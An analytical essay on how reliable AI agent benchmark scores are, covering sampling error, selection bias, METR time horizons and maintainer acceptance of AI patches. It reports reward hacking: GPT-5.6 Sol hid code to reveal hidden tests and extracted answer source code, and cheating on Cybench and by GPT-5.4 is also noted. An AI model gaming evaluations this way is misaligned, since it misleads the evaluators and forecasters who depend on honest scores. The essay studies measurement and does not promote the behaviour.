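In early September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all released models within about a week. Marie (2026), in *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*, compared the tables in their announcements and found that many of the numbers for rival models came from public leaderboards or from the rivals' own announcements. Copying a published score is fine if the setups match, but a company may run its new model with the latest harness and the highest effort, then compare the result with an older score that a rival earned under weaker settings.

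The tables also disagree about the same models.

| Benchmark and model | Anthropic's table (%) | Meta's table (%) |
|---|---|---|
| OSWorld 2.0, Opus 5 | 75.4 | 68.3 |
| AutomationBench, Opus 5 | 26.9 | 50.3 |
| AutomationBench, GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.6 | 46.7 |

Opus 5 leads GPT-5.6 Sol on AutomationBench by 7.3 points in Anthropic's table and 3.6 in Meta's. But a forecaster who took Opus 5's score from Anthropic's table and GPT-5.6 Sol's from Meta's would find GPT-5.6 Sol almost 20 points ahead. Marie suspects the tables differ in benchmark version, harness, tools, budgets or scoring, but the announcements don't give enough detail to tell which. Scores from a single table are safer to compare if one evaluator ran all of them.

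Harnesses can also have large effects on scores. Marie cites an experiment in which changing only the harness raised GPT-4 Turbo's score by 10.7 points. On SWE-Bench Pro V2, however, Dan and colleagues found that changing the harness affected the cost of running open-weight models more than their accuracy.

Developers may run different sets of tasks from the same benchmark. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI tested GPT-5 on 477 of the 500 Verified tasks and Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 489, because some tasks didn't run reliably on their systems. A model that passes 358 of 477 tasks scores 75%. On all 500, it could score from 71.6% to 76.2%, depending on how it did on the missing 23. Epoch AI, which leaves out 16 tasks itself, expects the real effect to be negligible.

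### How much of a score is luck

By the earlier formula, √(p(1 − p)/n), a score of 80% has a standard error of 4.2 points on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0 and 1.8 points on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. The 95% range, about two standard errors either way, is 72% to 88% on Terminal-Bench 2.0 and 76.5% to 83.5% on SWE-bench Verified. If two agents' errors are independent, the standard error of the difference between their scores is √2 times as large. A lead would then have to reach about 12 points on Terminal-Bench 2.0, or 5 on SWE-bench Verified, to be unlikely to result from chance. Testing both agents on the same tasks usually narrows this margin, because the same tasks tend to be hard for both.

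The formula combines luck in which tasks the benchmark contains with luck in how the agent performs in a given run. Bjarnason and colleagues measured the second kind with 60,000 runs on Verified, covering three models, two harnesses and ten repeats of each setup. Within each setup, the best and worst of the ten scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Setting the model's temperature to zero, which should in theory make it give the same answer every time, didn't remove the variation.

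DeepSWE-preview's scores varied between runs with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. The formula gives a total standard error of 2.1 points at its average score, so the standard error from the choice of tasks is about 1.5 points. Averaging ten runs would reduce the total only to 1.6 points, and reducing it much further would require more tasks rather than more runs.

Published margins of error often cover only the variation between repeated runs. On SWE-rebench, Opus 4.6 scored 65.3% with a standard error of 0.66 points, based on five runs of 57 tasks. The choice of those 57 tasks adds about 6 points of uncertainty. Snorkel AI shows 95% ranges of only 2 to 3 points either way for the top ten Terminal-Bench 2.0 entries, which presumably leave out the choice of tasks too. Such margins are suitable for comparing agents on the tasks tested, but they are too narrow for estimating how good an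 agent is at that kind of work in general.

Even the formula can understate the error, because it assumes that tasks are independent. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) found that standard errors on some tests more than tripled once it treated related questions as groups. The tasks in Verified come from only 12 projects, and an agent that solves one Django task will probably do well on others.

### Why the best score is usually too high

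A developer who runs an agent ten times and publishes the highest score is probably reporting a lucky run. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the published score will be about 2.3 points above the agent's average. In one of Bjarnason and colleagues' setups, the model Qwen3-32B averaged 23.9% over ten runs, and its best run scored 26.4%.

Choosing among versions of a model has the same effect. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that Meta privately tested 27 variants on a chatbot leaderboard before it launched Llama 4. If all 27 had been equally good, the best score would still have been about two standard errors above their true level.

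This kind of selection also occurs on a public leaderboard, even when every developer submits one honest run, because readers look at the top entry. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (*SOTA or Luck?*, 2026) estimated the resulting bias for 14 benchmarks. They repeatedly drew random samples of a benchmark's tasks, ranked the agents on each sample, and measured how far the winner's score exceeded its score on the full benchmark. They then scaled that excess to the benchmark's full size. On SWE-bench Verified, which had 173 entries, the two leaders tied at 79.2%, and the estimated bias was 0.9 points.

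The estimated bias is small compared with the effects of contamination or mismatched settings, but large compared with the usual margin of a new record. The top score on Verified rose 13 times in 2025, by a median of 0.8 points, and seven of those increases were smaller than the estimated bias. Xu and colleagues put 13 entries in a leading group that can't be ranked from the data. Across the 14 benchmarks, the bias ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points, and the two largest values came from benchmarks with 50 tasks.

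In a test of the correction, the leading agent was chosen on half of a benchmark's tasks and then scored on the other half. Its score on the first half was too high by 2.4 points on average, and the correction reduced the error to 0.7 points. But the correction covers only luck in the choice of tasks. If a developer picks the best of several runs before submitting, that adds further bias, which outsiders can't estimate unless the developer discloses the number of runs.

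## Time-horizon estimates and how cheating is scored

METR's time horizon is an estimate of the length of task that a model completes half the time. An error of a few percentage points in a pass rate can change this estimate by a factor of two, which matters because many forecasts extrapolate from time horizons. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, calling the measure "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs".

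### From pass rates to hours

METR introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). Estimating it requires a set of tasks with known human completion times. The set in use in early 2026, called Time Horizon 1.1, has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second and the longest more than 20 hours.

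METR times skilled contractors on the tasks and uses the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times as the human time for each task. Where it has no reliable timing, it uses an expert's estimate. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, put the share of tasks without reliable timing at 29%.

The model then attempts each task about six to eight times. AI models, keyword searches and people flag runs that may involve cheating, and several reviewers decide whether to rescore them. METR fits a curve to the results, in which the chance of success on a task of human length t is

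p(t) = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β)

The time horizon is h, because the chance of success is 50% when t equals h. The slope β determines how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. METR estimates h and β separately for each model, giving less weight to tasks from large families of similar tasks. To get a 95% interval, it resamples the task families, tasks and attempts at random many times and refits the curve each time.

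METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that the horizon is not the length of time an agent can work by itself, since agents usually finish a task several times faster than a person would. A two-hour horizon also doesn't mean that an agent has a 50% chance of completing every two-hour task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, but on tasks between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always passed about a third, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

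### Why a few long tasks decide the estimate

Only 31 of the 228 tasks take people eight hours or more, and none takes over 30 hours. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that people completed timed runs of only five of those 31, so the lengths of the other 26 are estimates. For a model with a horizon of ten or twenty hours, these long tasks largely determine where the curve crosses 50%.

Rearranging the formula shows how much each of them can matter. If a model passes a share p of tasks of length t, then

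h = t × (p/(1 − p))^(1/β)

Anthropic's Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes, which implies a slope (β) of about 0.59. With that slope, a model that passes half of all 12-hour tasks has a 50% horizon of 12 hours, one that passes 60% has a horizon of 24 hours, and one that passes 70% has a horizon of about 50 hours. Ten percentage points on the 31 longest tasks is about three tasks, so a handful of extra passes could double the estimate. This is only a rough guide, because the real fit uses all 228 tasks and can also change the slope.

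METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) recalculated Opus 4.6's time horizon without the roughly 15% of tasks that are public, and the estimate fell by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes. Most other models' horizons changed by 5% to 10%. The difference came mainly from long machine-learning tasks in RE-Bench. On one of these tasks, the success rate rose from 0% for Opus 4.5 to 100% for Opus 4.6; on three others, it rose from 25% or 50% to between 86% and 100%.

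That pattern could be a sign of contamination, but the 40% drop mostly shows how far a few tasks can move the estimate and is probably not a correction for contamination. Anthropic said it had not trained on the public tasks, METR found no sign of memorization in simple checks, and Opus 4.6 also does well on similar optimization problems elsewhere.

Failures on very easy tasks can raise a model's estimated time horizon. When METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 passed everything under 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered record was strictly better. Failures on short tasks are very unlikely under the logistic curve, so a few of them flatten the fit, and a flatter curve crosses 50% at a longer task length. A grader that wrongly fails a strong model on an easy task could therefore raise the model's time horizon while lowering its pass rate.

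### When the scoring rule decides the result

METR detected more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any public model it had previously tested in its standard harness. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests. In another, it extracted source code that stated the expected answer.

METR calculated the horizon in three ways. The last column of the table shows the pass rate each estimate implies on 11.3-hour tasks, using the slope from Opus 4.6 as an illustration.

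| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% horizon (hours) | 95% interval (hours) | Equivalent pass rate on 11.3-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures | 11.3 | 5 to 40 | 50% |
| Discarded | 71 | 13 to 11,400 | 75% |
| Counted as successes | Over 270 | | Over 87% |

A gap between 50% and 87% on an ordinary benchmark would be large but easy to interpret. Converted to hours, the gap is a factor of 24, or well over a year of progress at recent rates. The interval of 5 to 40 hours doesn't reflect this disagreement about scoring, because it assumes that counting cheating as failure is correct.

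Discarding attempts that involved cheating works badly here because it left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that best measure a model at this level. The upper end of the resulting interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

METR's standard rule counts cheating as failure, which probably underestimates GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon. The size of the error depends on what share of the tasks it cheated on it could have solved honestly, which nobody has measured. Under the slope used in the table, its horizon would be about 21 hours if it could have solved a quarter of them and about 42 hours if it could have solved half. Both shares are guesses, and METR considers its 228-task suite unreliable above 16 hours. The evidence supports "probably above 11 hours" better than any specific estimate.

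Missed cheating, by contrast, raises the standard estimate. On the same rough arithmetic, wrongly counting one more long task as passed adds about a quarter to a 12-hour horizon. A review that catches nearly all the cheating can therefore still leave the horizon noticeably too high.

GPT-5.4 seems to have posed a similar problem a few months earlier. In an AI-generated news article about METR's preliminary results, Smith puts GPT-5.4's time horizon at about 5.7 hours when reward hacking counts as failure, and attributes the model's high score to gaming the evaluation. The figure needs some caution because the article describes a time horizon as how long a model can operate before it needs human help, a misreading METR warns against.

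### What the January 2026 revision changed

In January 2026 METR replaced its original suite of 170 tasks with Time Horizon 1.1, adding 73 tasks, removing 15 and updating 53. Most of the removals and updates dealt with confusing descriptions, scoring errors or tasks that were easy to cheat on. METR also moved from its own testing software, Vivaria, to Inspect, which the UK's AI Security Institute developed.

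The table shows what happened to some of the METR estimates, in minutes.

| Model | Original suite | Time Horizon 1.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 0314 | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4 1106 | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

Nearly all the new estimates were within the old intervals, but estimates went down for the oldest models in the table and up for the newer ones, which made the trend steeper. For models released since 2023, the doubling time fell from 165 days to 131. Over the whole period since 2019 it stayed at about 196 days, although METR reused its old estimates for the earliest models instead of retesting them.

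METR attributes most of the change to the tasks and to random variation between runs, and thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty. The move to Inspect mattered less overall, but on the old tasks GPT-4o scored significantly worse under Inspect, and its estimated horizon fell from 9.2 minutes to 6.0.

The larger suite narrowed the intervals. The upper limit for Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times its central estimate. But most of the new long tasks were ones nobody had timed. Of the tasks lasting eight hours or more, people had completed timed runs of six of 14 in the original suite and five of 31 in the new one. The narrower interval reflects the larger number of tasks but does not account for uncertainty about how long they really take.

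### Corrections that fall mainly on the newest models

On March 3, 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting. Its software had included a penalty for steep slopes, which made every curve a little too flat. Removing the penalty cut recent models' horizons by up to 20% and changed earlier models' horizons less. METR then tested how other reasonable choices would affect the results.

| Change to the analysis | Effect on recent models' 50% horizons |
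|---|---|
| Different curve shapes | Down by up to 35% |
| Capping every task at 8 hours | Down by 10% to 15% |
| Adjusting for errors in task lengths | Down by about 30%, possibly anywhere from 0% to 60% |

Correcting for errors in task lengths lowers the time-horizon estimate, because the tasks listed as longest disproportionately include ones whose length experts overestimated. A model that passes a task listed at 20 hours may have passed one that takes 10. METR calculates that 80% of experts' estimates are within a factor of four of the true length.

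The reductions overlap, so adding them would overcorrect. For Opus 4.6, adjusting the task lengths and using only private tasks gives 5 hours 20 minutes, less than half the published 12 hours. That is still roughly the bottom of the published interval, which *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives as 5.3 to 66 hours. METR thinks the choice of tasks is a bigger source of uncertainty than any of these analysis choices.

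Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the 12-hour figure literally either. In January, Cotra predicted that the leading model would have a time horizon of about 24 hours by the end of 2026. By early March, Cotra considered this much too conservative, because Opus 4.6 had arrived only two and a half months after a model with a horizon of about five hours. An imprecise estimate can still be good evidence of rapid progress when the previous estimate was much lower.

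### Running out of long tasks

By June 2026 the suite was too easy to measure the limits of the most capable models. METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks before release and couldn't establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. METR concluded that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, but it based this partly on the general trend and on information from Anthropic.

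Harder tasks are expensive to build. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* calculates that having two people complete each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours of specialist work and could easily cost over a million dollars, not counting the cost of designing the tasks. Estimating the times instead of measuring them would save money but bring back the errors just described.

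*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published in November, reports METR's results from a harder set of tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR estimates that some of the new tasks would take people far longer than the old ones, and it found that some AI capabilities are still improving exponentially. But the January revision changed some estimates by more than half, so forecasters shouldn't simply add the new figures to the old series. It is safer to link the two by comparing models that METR has tested on both sets of tasks.

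The November report also includes tasks that require judgment, and the results were much less impressive. Newsroom America reports that one task asked models to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the more open-ended tasks and said much more work was needed.

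### What the critics dispute

Statisticians who have reanalyzed METR's data mostly dispute the estimated lengths of the time horizons rather than their growth. Nguyen and Fithian dropped the assumption that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. They found that difficulty hardly increases between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Leading models passed through this range between GPT-4, with a horizon of about 4 minutes, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with one of about an hour. Part of the apparent progress in those years may therefore have been easier than the graph suggests. They don't dispute the exponential growth, which continued after models had passed this range.

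The human times are another weak point. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, notes that METR's averages leave out people who tried a task and failed. Including those attempts raises the horizons by 28% to 47%, because the tasks were harder for people than the successful times suggest. METR's adjustment for errors in task lengths lowers the horizons, so it isn't clear that the published figures are too high overall. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people's times would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

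The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of ErnestScribbler's analysis. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same amount does not change the growth rate, and even a large error in the latest estimate has limited effect on a trend fitted to many models. One untested possibility is that METR gave harder tasks to stronger people, which would make the long tasks look shorter than they are and the published growth rate too low.

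A more basic objection is that the tasks are too tidy. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares time horizons with OpenAI's and Google's data on AI use inside their own companies. Naam calculates that the leading model's 80% horizon in September 2026 was 26.7 hours on METR's scale, which is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's.

The size of that gap is doubtful because METR didn't measure the 26.7 hours. Naam extrapolated that figure from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Naam's ratio implies an 80% horizon of about 12 minutes for OpenAI's internal work. METR's own data give about 70 minutes for Opus 4.6, a model from early 2026, so a nearly sixfold gap remains without any extrapolation.

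METR accepts much of this objection. It describes its tasks as "cleaner" than real work because they are self-contained and a program can score them, and it found in its original paper that agents did worse on messier tasks. It compares the people it timed to new hires or freelancers, who lack the background knowledge of someone already familiar with the project. It also expects horizons for different kinds of economically valuable work to vary by several orders of magnitude. A sixfold gap between METR's tasks and research inside OpenAI is compatible with all of this, but it does rule out reading a 12-hour horizon as the ability to take over a day and a half of an employee's ordinary work.

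## Passing tests compared with producing usable work

An agent can fix a bug without cheating, pass a sound set of tests and still produce code that the project's developers wouldn't accept. Its score is correct, but anyone who reads it as the share of work the agent can do unaided will overestimate what it can do. Several studies have measured this gap by asking developers to review code that passed the tests or by tracking what happens when people use agents at work.

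### What maintainers would accept

In METR's *Research Update* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the maintainers' tests on 38% of 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects, give or take 19 points. METR staff read some of the agent's changes and found none that a project could merge (accept into its main code) as it stood. The usual problems were thin test coverage, bad formatting and poor code quality. Because the agent passed only seven tasks, the study is better evidence that there is a gap between passing tests and producing usable work than of how large that gap is.

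METR (2026) published a larger study in March, using existing Epoch AI runs on SWE-bench Verified. Four active maintainers, two from scikit-learn and one each from Sphinx and pytest, reviewed 296 patches that five models had written for 95 tasks. Of the patches, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers didn't know which patches came from an AI. METR told them to ignore missing tests, because nobody had asked the agents to write any.

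To find out how strict the maintainers were, METR also gave them 47 human-written fixes that their projects had merged years before. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. METR therefore divides the models' acceptance rates by 68%, so a model whose patches were accepted as often as the human ones would score 100%.

METR's averages imply that the agents passed the tests on about 57% of tasks and that maintainers would have merged their patches on about 22%. Maintainers would therefore have merged about 39% of the AI patches that passed, compared with 68% of the human ones. Dividing the 22% by 68%, to account for the human patches that maintainers would also have rejected, raises it to about a third, which is 24 points below the test score.

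METR's margin of error understates the uncertainty in the adjustment because it treats the 68% acceptance rate for human patches as exact. With only 47 human patches, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 81%, which would put the gap between 17 and 30 points. Some maintainers may also have recognized fixes from their own projects. If that made them more lenient, the 68% is too high and the gap is smaller than estimated.

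The gap was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Since Sphinx and pytest had one reviewer each, pytest's larger gap could come from the project or from one demanding reviewer.

METR also used both sets of verdicts to calculate time horizons.

| Model | Passing patches reviewed | Horizon by tests (minutes) | Horizon by maintainers (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30 | 4 | 2 |
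| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 51 | 31 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 60 | 35 | 4 |
| GPT-5 | 61 | 39 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63 | 50 | 8 |

The exact ratios in this table are uncertain. SWE-bench Verified covers a narrow range of task lengths, so METR had to extrapolate to get the shortest horizons. METR also doesn't mention adjusting the horizons for the 68% baseline. But for every model, the horizon based on maintainers' decisions is shorter than the one based on tests, and METR considers that result robust.

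It is much less clear whether the gap is growing. The models' acceptance rate rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than their test scores (standard error 5.5). When METR kept only the models that had led the field at release, the difference fell to 4.1 points (standard error 12.1). For scikit-learn alone, acceptance rose faster than test scores.

### Wrong code and unwelcome code

Some of the maintainers' rejections do show that the score was wrong. METR recorded the main reason for each rejection, and two of the categories were patches that didn't properly solve the problem and patches that broke something else. A corrected score should count these patches as failures, because the grader accepted them incorrectly. It should still count a patch as a pass if it works but is verbose or ignores the project's conventions.

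The reasons for rejecting patches varied between models. Opus 4 produced only slightly more mergeable patches than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but on many more tasks code quality was the only objection. Sonnet 4.5 then improved mostly on code quality. GPT-5 passed almost as many tasks as Sonnet 4.5, but its code quality was substantially worse than the Anthropic models'. Models with nearly equal scores can therefore leave reviewers with very different amounts of work.

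METR assumed that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the tests. As a check, it showed the maintainers 31 failing patches from 27 tasks, and they would have accepted a patch on only one of those tasks. That is fewer false rejections than OpenAI's audit of the same benchmark would suggest, although METR didn't choose the patches at random.

### A benchmark for mergeable code

Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, tried to build maintainers' standards into a benchmark. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan et al., 2026) describes 150 tasks written by more than 20 open-source developers, who spent over 40 hours on each. The developers divided their requirements into blockers, which would stop a merge, and lesser points such as readability. A solution that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise, its score is the weighted share of requirements it meets.

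Ordinary tests check whether the code works. Other checks run the agent's own tests on the old code, where they should fail, or limit which files the agent may change. A language model grades style and design. At launch in June 2026, Opus 4.8 led with 51.8% on all 150 tasks, 34.3% on the hardest 100 and 13.4% on the hardest 50. These scores aren't the share of solutions a maintainer would merge, because a solution can clear every blocker and still lose points for style. The pass rate, which Cognition reports separately, is therefore at least as high as the score.

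One task asks for a new function that prints warnings throughout a project. Opus 4.8 consistently used it for the first line of a multi-line warning and printed the remaining lines the old way. The output was identical, but the code would break if someone later changed where the function sends its messages, and the maintainer had made this grounds for rejecting the change. Many reviewers would object to that code, but a model that fails on this point has still written a program that works today.

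Cognition has an interest in the results because it trains its own coding models and ranks them on the benchmark. It keeps the tasks private to avoid contamination, so outsiders can't easily check the grading. Its accuracy claim is also inconsistent. Lu and colleagues report 81% once as the reduction in false positives compared with SWE-Bench Pro, and once as the reduction in all grading errors compared with other leading benchmarks.

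The later revisions, however, did not favor Cognition's model. Version 1.1 gives a zero to runs flagged for unfair use of the internet, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), published in October, introduced tasks with 43% more blockers and reference solutions that change 89% more lines on average. Cognition's SWE-2 fell from 50.0% on version 1.1 to 23.9% on version 2.0, and from third place to sixth among the eight models compared. Opus 5.5 stayed first, though its score fell from 54.6% to 45.5%. These drops do not correct the older scores, because version 2.0 has more demanding tasks.

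### Agents at work

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents finish tasks that the company's researchers give them. In October 2026, agents working without human help completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) adds that success rates ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

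If the two groups of tasks typically take 2.8 and 5.7 hours, fitting METR's logistic curve to these rates gives a 50% time horizon of about 2.2 hours. The older Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 12 hours on METR's own tasks.

The comparison is rough because OpenAI's researchers choose what to delegate. OpenAI warns that they may have become better at picking suitable tasks, which could explain part of the rise since March. The Rundown AI notes that OpenAI's success charts leave out uncertain outcomes. If most of those were failures, the true success rates are lower.

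People can find agents very valuable even when agents complete less than half of their tasks and users throw away much of the output. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) describes a survey of 101 people in which the median respondent would hypothetically give up 40% of their team's headcount to keep frontier agents for three months. But OpenAI's researchers also complained about "AI slop" and poor research judgment.

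Productivity experiments measure the benefit more directly, by comparing how long people take with and without AI. METR's first experiment, in early 2025, found that experienced open-source developers took 19% longer when they could use AI, with a 95% interval from 2% to 39%. At the time, the best models could already resolve about half of the SWE-bench Verified tasks.

METR (2026) reported a second experiment in February, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Developers from the first experiment now took 18% less time with AI, and new recruits took 4% less, but the intervals for both estimates included zero. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalyzed the same data and found a speedup of 6% overall and 12% on tasks where developers had expected AI to help substantially.

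METR thinks the true speedup was probably larger. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI, and others refused to take part. The experiment therefore missed many of the tasks and people that AI helps most.

METR's latest experiment, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), avoids this problem by giving all participants the same task. They had eight hours to make a model-training script run faster, using either Fable 5 or Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times. Because this pilot compares two models, it can't show how much either one speeds up work compared with using no AI. Its measure of success, running time, is easy to check automatically but doesn't show whether colleagues would want to maintain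 the code.

Evidence on whole companies is limited in a similar way, because faster progress on benchmark-like tasks doesn't establish how much agents help with messier research. METR estimated that Anthropic's progress on clearly defined tasks was 1.9 times its historical rate, and thought AI assistance probably explained most of the increase. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

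### Would feedback close the gap?

The maintainer study compared finished human work with AI first drafts, which the agents produced in one attempt with no feedback. OpenAI points out that the human fixes behind these benchmarks often came from long exchanges between contributors and maintainers. METR accepts this objection and thinks better prompts could probably solve many of the quality problems, so it doesn't claim to have found a basic limit on what agents can do.

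METR never sent the maintainers' comments back to the agents, so its study can't test the objection directly. But the maintainers also rated how close each patch was to being mergeable. About 33% of the agents' attempts passed the tests and were rated at least 80% of the way to mergeable, compared with the 22% that maintainers would have merged. So roughly a third of the rejected agent patches needed only finishing touches, compared with about half of the rejected human patches.

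FrontierCode gives some evidence about prompts. Its agents receive the project's guidelines on testing, formatting and style, and the best model still scored only 34.3% on the hardest 100 tasks at launch. However, nobody ran the same tasks without the guidelines, which may have helped a good deal. The task descriptions are also deliberately short, a third the length of SWE-Bench Pro's, and more detailed ones might have prevented some failures.

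OpenAI's data are the best evidence that feedback helps. The Rundown AI reports that more than half of successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed human intervention. If that was also true in October, when agents completed 35% of such tasks alone, the total success rate with help must have been over 70%, at least double the rate without it.

That help takes up someone's time, though. If a maintainer's comments turn a rejected patch into a good one, the agent is more useful than its first draft suggested, but it hasn't done the job unaided. For a company deciding whether to buy a coding tool, the relevant figures are probably the success rate with feedback and the hours spent reviewing. For someone asking whether AI research could continue without people, the unaided rate matters more, unless another AI can give the feedback.

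### Correcting a score and judging its relevance

The gap between passing tests and producing usable work should be discounted separately from cheating and grader errors. If an agent scores 60%, but 5 of those points come from copied answers it couldn't have produced itself, its corrected score is 55%, which can be compared with other models' corrected scores. To estimate how often a maintainer would accept the agent's work, a forecaster can then multiply 55% by an acceptance rate. METR's data suggest a rate of about 57% after the adjustment for strict reviewers, which gives 31%. A chart of test scores should still show 55%, because the agent legitimately passed that share of the tasks.

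Keeping the two steps apart also prevents double counting. METR's acceptance rate already includes rejections for code that didn't work, so applying it to a score already corrected for false acceptances would subtract those failures twice. OpenAI's 46% needs no such conversion, because it already describes work that researchers wanted done.

The conversion also depends on the decision being made. Poor style matters to a team that will maintain the code for years, but matters little to someone who needs a program once. An attacker's code only has to work, so untidiness is no reason to discount a score on a hacking benchmark. Even for ordinary software, the 57% figure is dated. The newest model in METR's study was Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, and later models may write code that maintainers are more willing to accept.

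## How large the typical correction is

The largest corrections to published agent scores include a fall of 31 percentage points and a rise of about 15. Part of that spread comes from measuring in percentage points, because a score of 87% can fall further than a score of 50% but can't rise as far.

### A common scale

The log-odds of a pass rate p are ln(p/(1 − p)), where p/(1 − p) is the number of passes per failure. When Jain sealed SWE-Bench Pro, Opus 4.8 went from 6.8 passes per failure to 2.7, and Composer 2.5 went from 3.0 to 1.2. Both ratios shrank by a factor of about 2.5, a fall of 0.92 in log-odds. In percentage points, Opus 4.8 fell by 14.1 and Composer 2.5 by 20.7. Composer 2.5 lost more points because it started closer to 50%, where the same proportional change in passes per failure affects more tasks.

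Log-odds also show how serious a correction to a low score can be, even when the drop in percentage points is small. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) recounts a 2024 reanalysis of SWE-bench by Aleithan and colleagues, which removed passes that came from leaked solutions or weak tests. The score of SWE-agent, an early agent, fell from about 12.5% to 4%. It lost 8.5 points, or two thirds of its passes, and its log-odds fell by 1.23.

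Multiplying a small change in log-odds by 100p(1 − p), where p is the score as a fraction, converts it back into percentage points. A change of 0.1 equals 2.5 points at a score of 50%, 1.6 at 80% and about half a point at 95%.

The log-odds scale exaggerates corrections to scores very close to 100%. Opus 5 failed four of the 642 tasks in SWE-Bench Pro V2. If six of its passes turned out to be wrong, its log-odds would fall by 0.93, as much as Composer 2.5's did when its score fell by 20.7 points. For scores above about 95%, counting tasks is better than using log-odds.

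### The corrections side by side

Several corrections in the next table come from audits of graders. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) wrote stronger tests for SWE-bench Verified and regraded patches that had passed the original tests. In *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) used an AI auditor to look for faulty tasks, then recalculated leaderboards without them.

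Two more cases involve τ-bench, which tests customer-service agents on simulated customers. In *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, Liu (2026) found that the public leaderboard HAL had graded only 51% of its general-purpose agent's conversations and recorded the rest as failures. In *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable*, Chen (2026) describes an error that inflated scores instead. Chen's own harness checked the database after the grader had already loaded the correct answer into it, so many failed attempts looked successful.

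The table runs from the largest fall in log-odds to the largest rise. It leaves out time horizons, which aren't pass rates.

| System | Benchmark | Raw (%) | Corrected (%) | Points | Log-odds | Method and source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several agents pooled | τ-bench | 94.3 | 65.5 | −28.8 | −2.16 | Replay on a clean database, Chen |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | Commit0 | 50.0 | 18.8 | −31.2 | −1.46 | History removed, Zhong and colleagues |
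| SWE-agent | SWE-bench | 12.5 | 4.0 | −8.5 | −1.23 | Leaks and weak tests removed, *Beyond the Leaderboard* |
| Composer 2.5 | SWE-Bench Pro | 74.7 | 54.0 | −20.7 | −0.92 | Sealed rerun, Jain |
| Opus 4.8 | SWE-Bench Pro | 87.1 | 73.0 | −14.1 | −0.92 | Sealed rerun, Jain |
| TRAE | SWE-bench Verified | 78.8 | 62.2 | −16.6 | −0.81 | Stronger tests, Yu and colleagues |
| 22 models pooled | Cybench | 41.5 | 26.1 | −15.4 | −0.70 | Cheated passes disqualified, Kouremetis and colleagues |
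| Qwen3-Coder Next | SWE-Bench Pro | 57.8 | 43.4 | −14.4 | −0.58 | Later commits removed, Gupta and colleagues |
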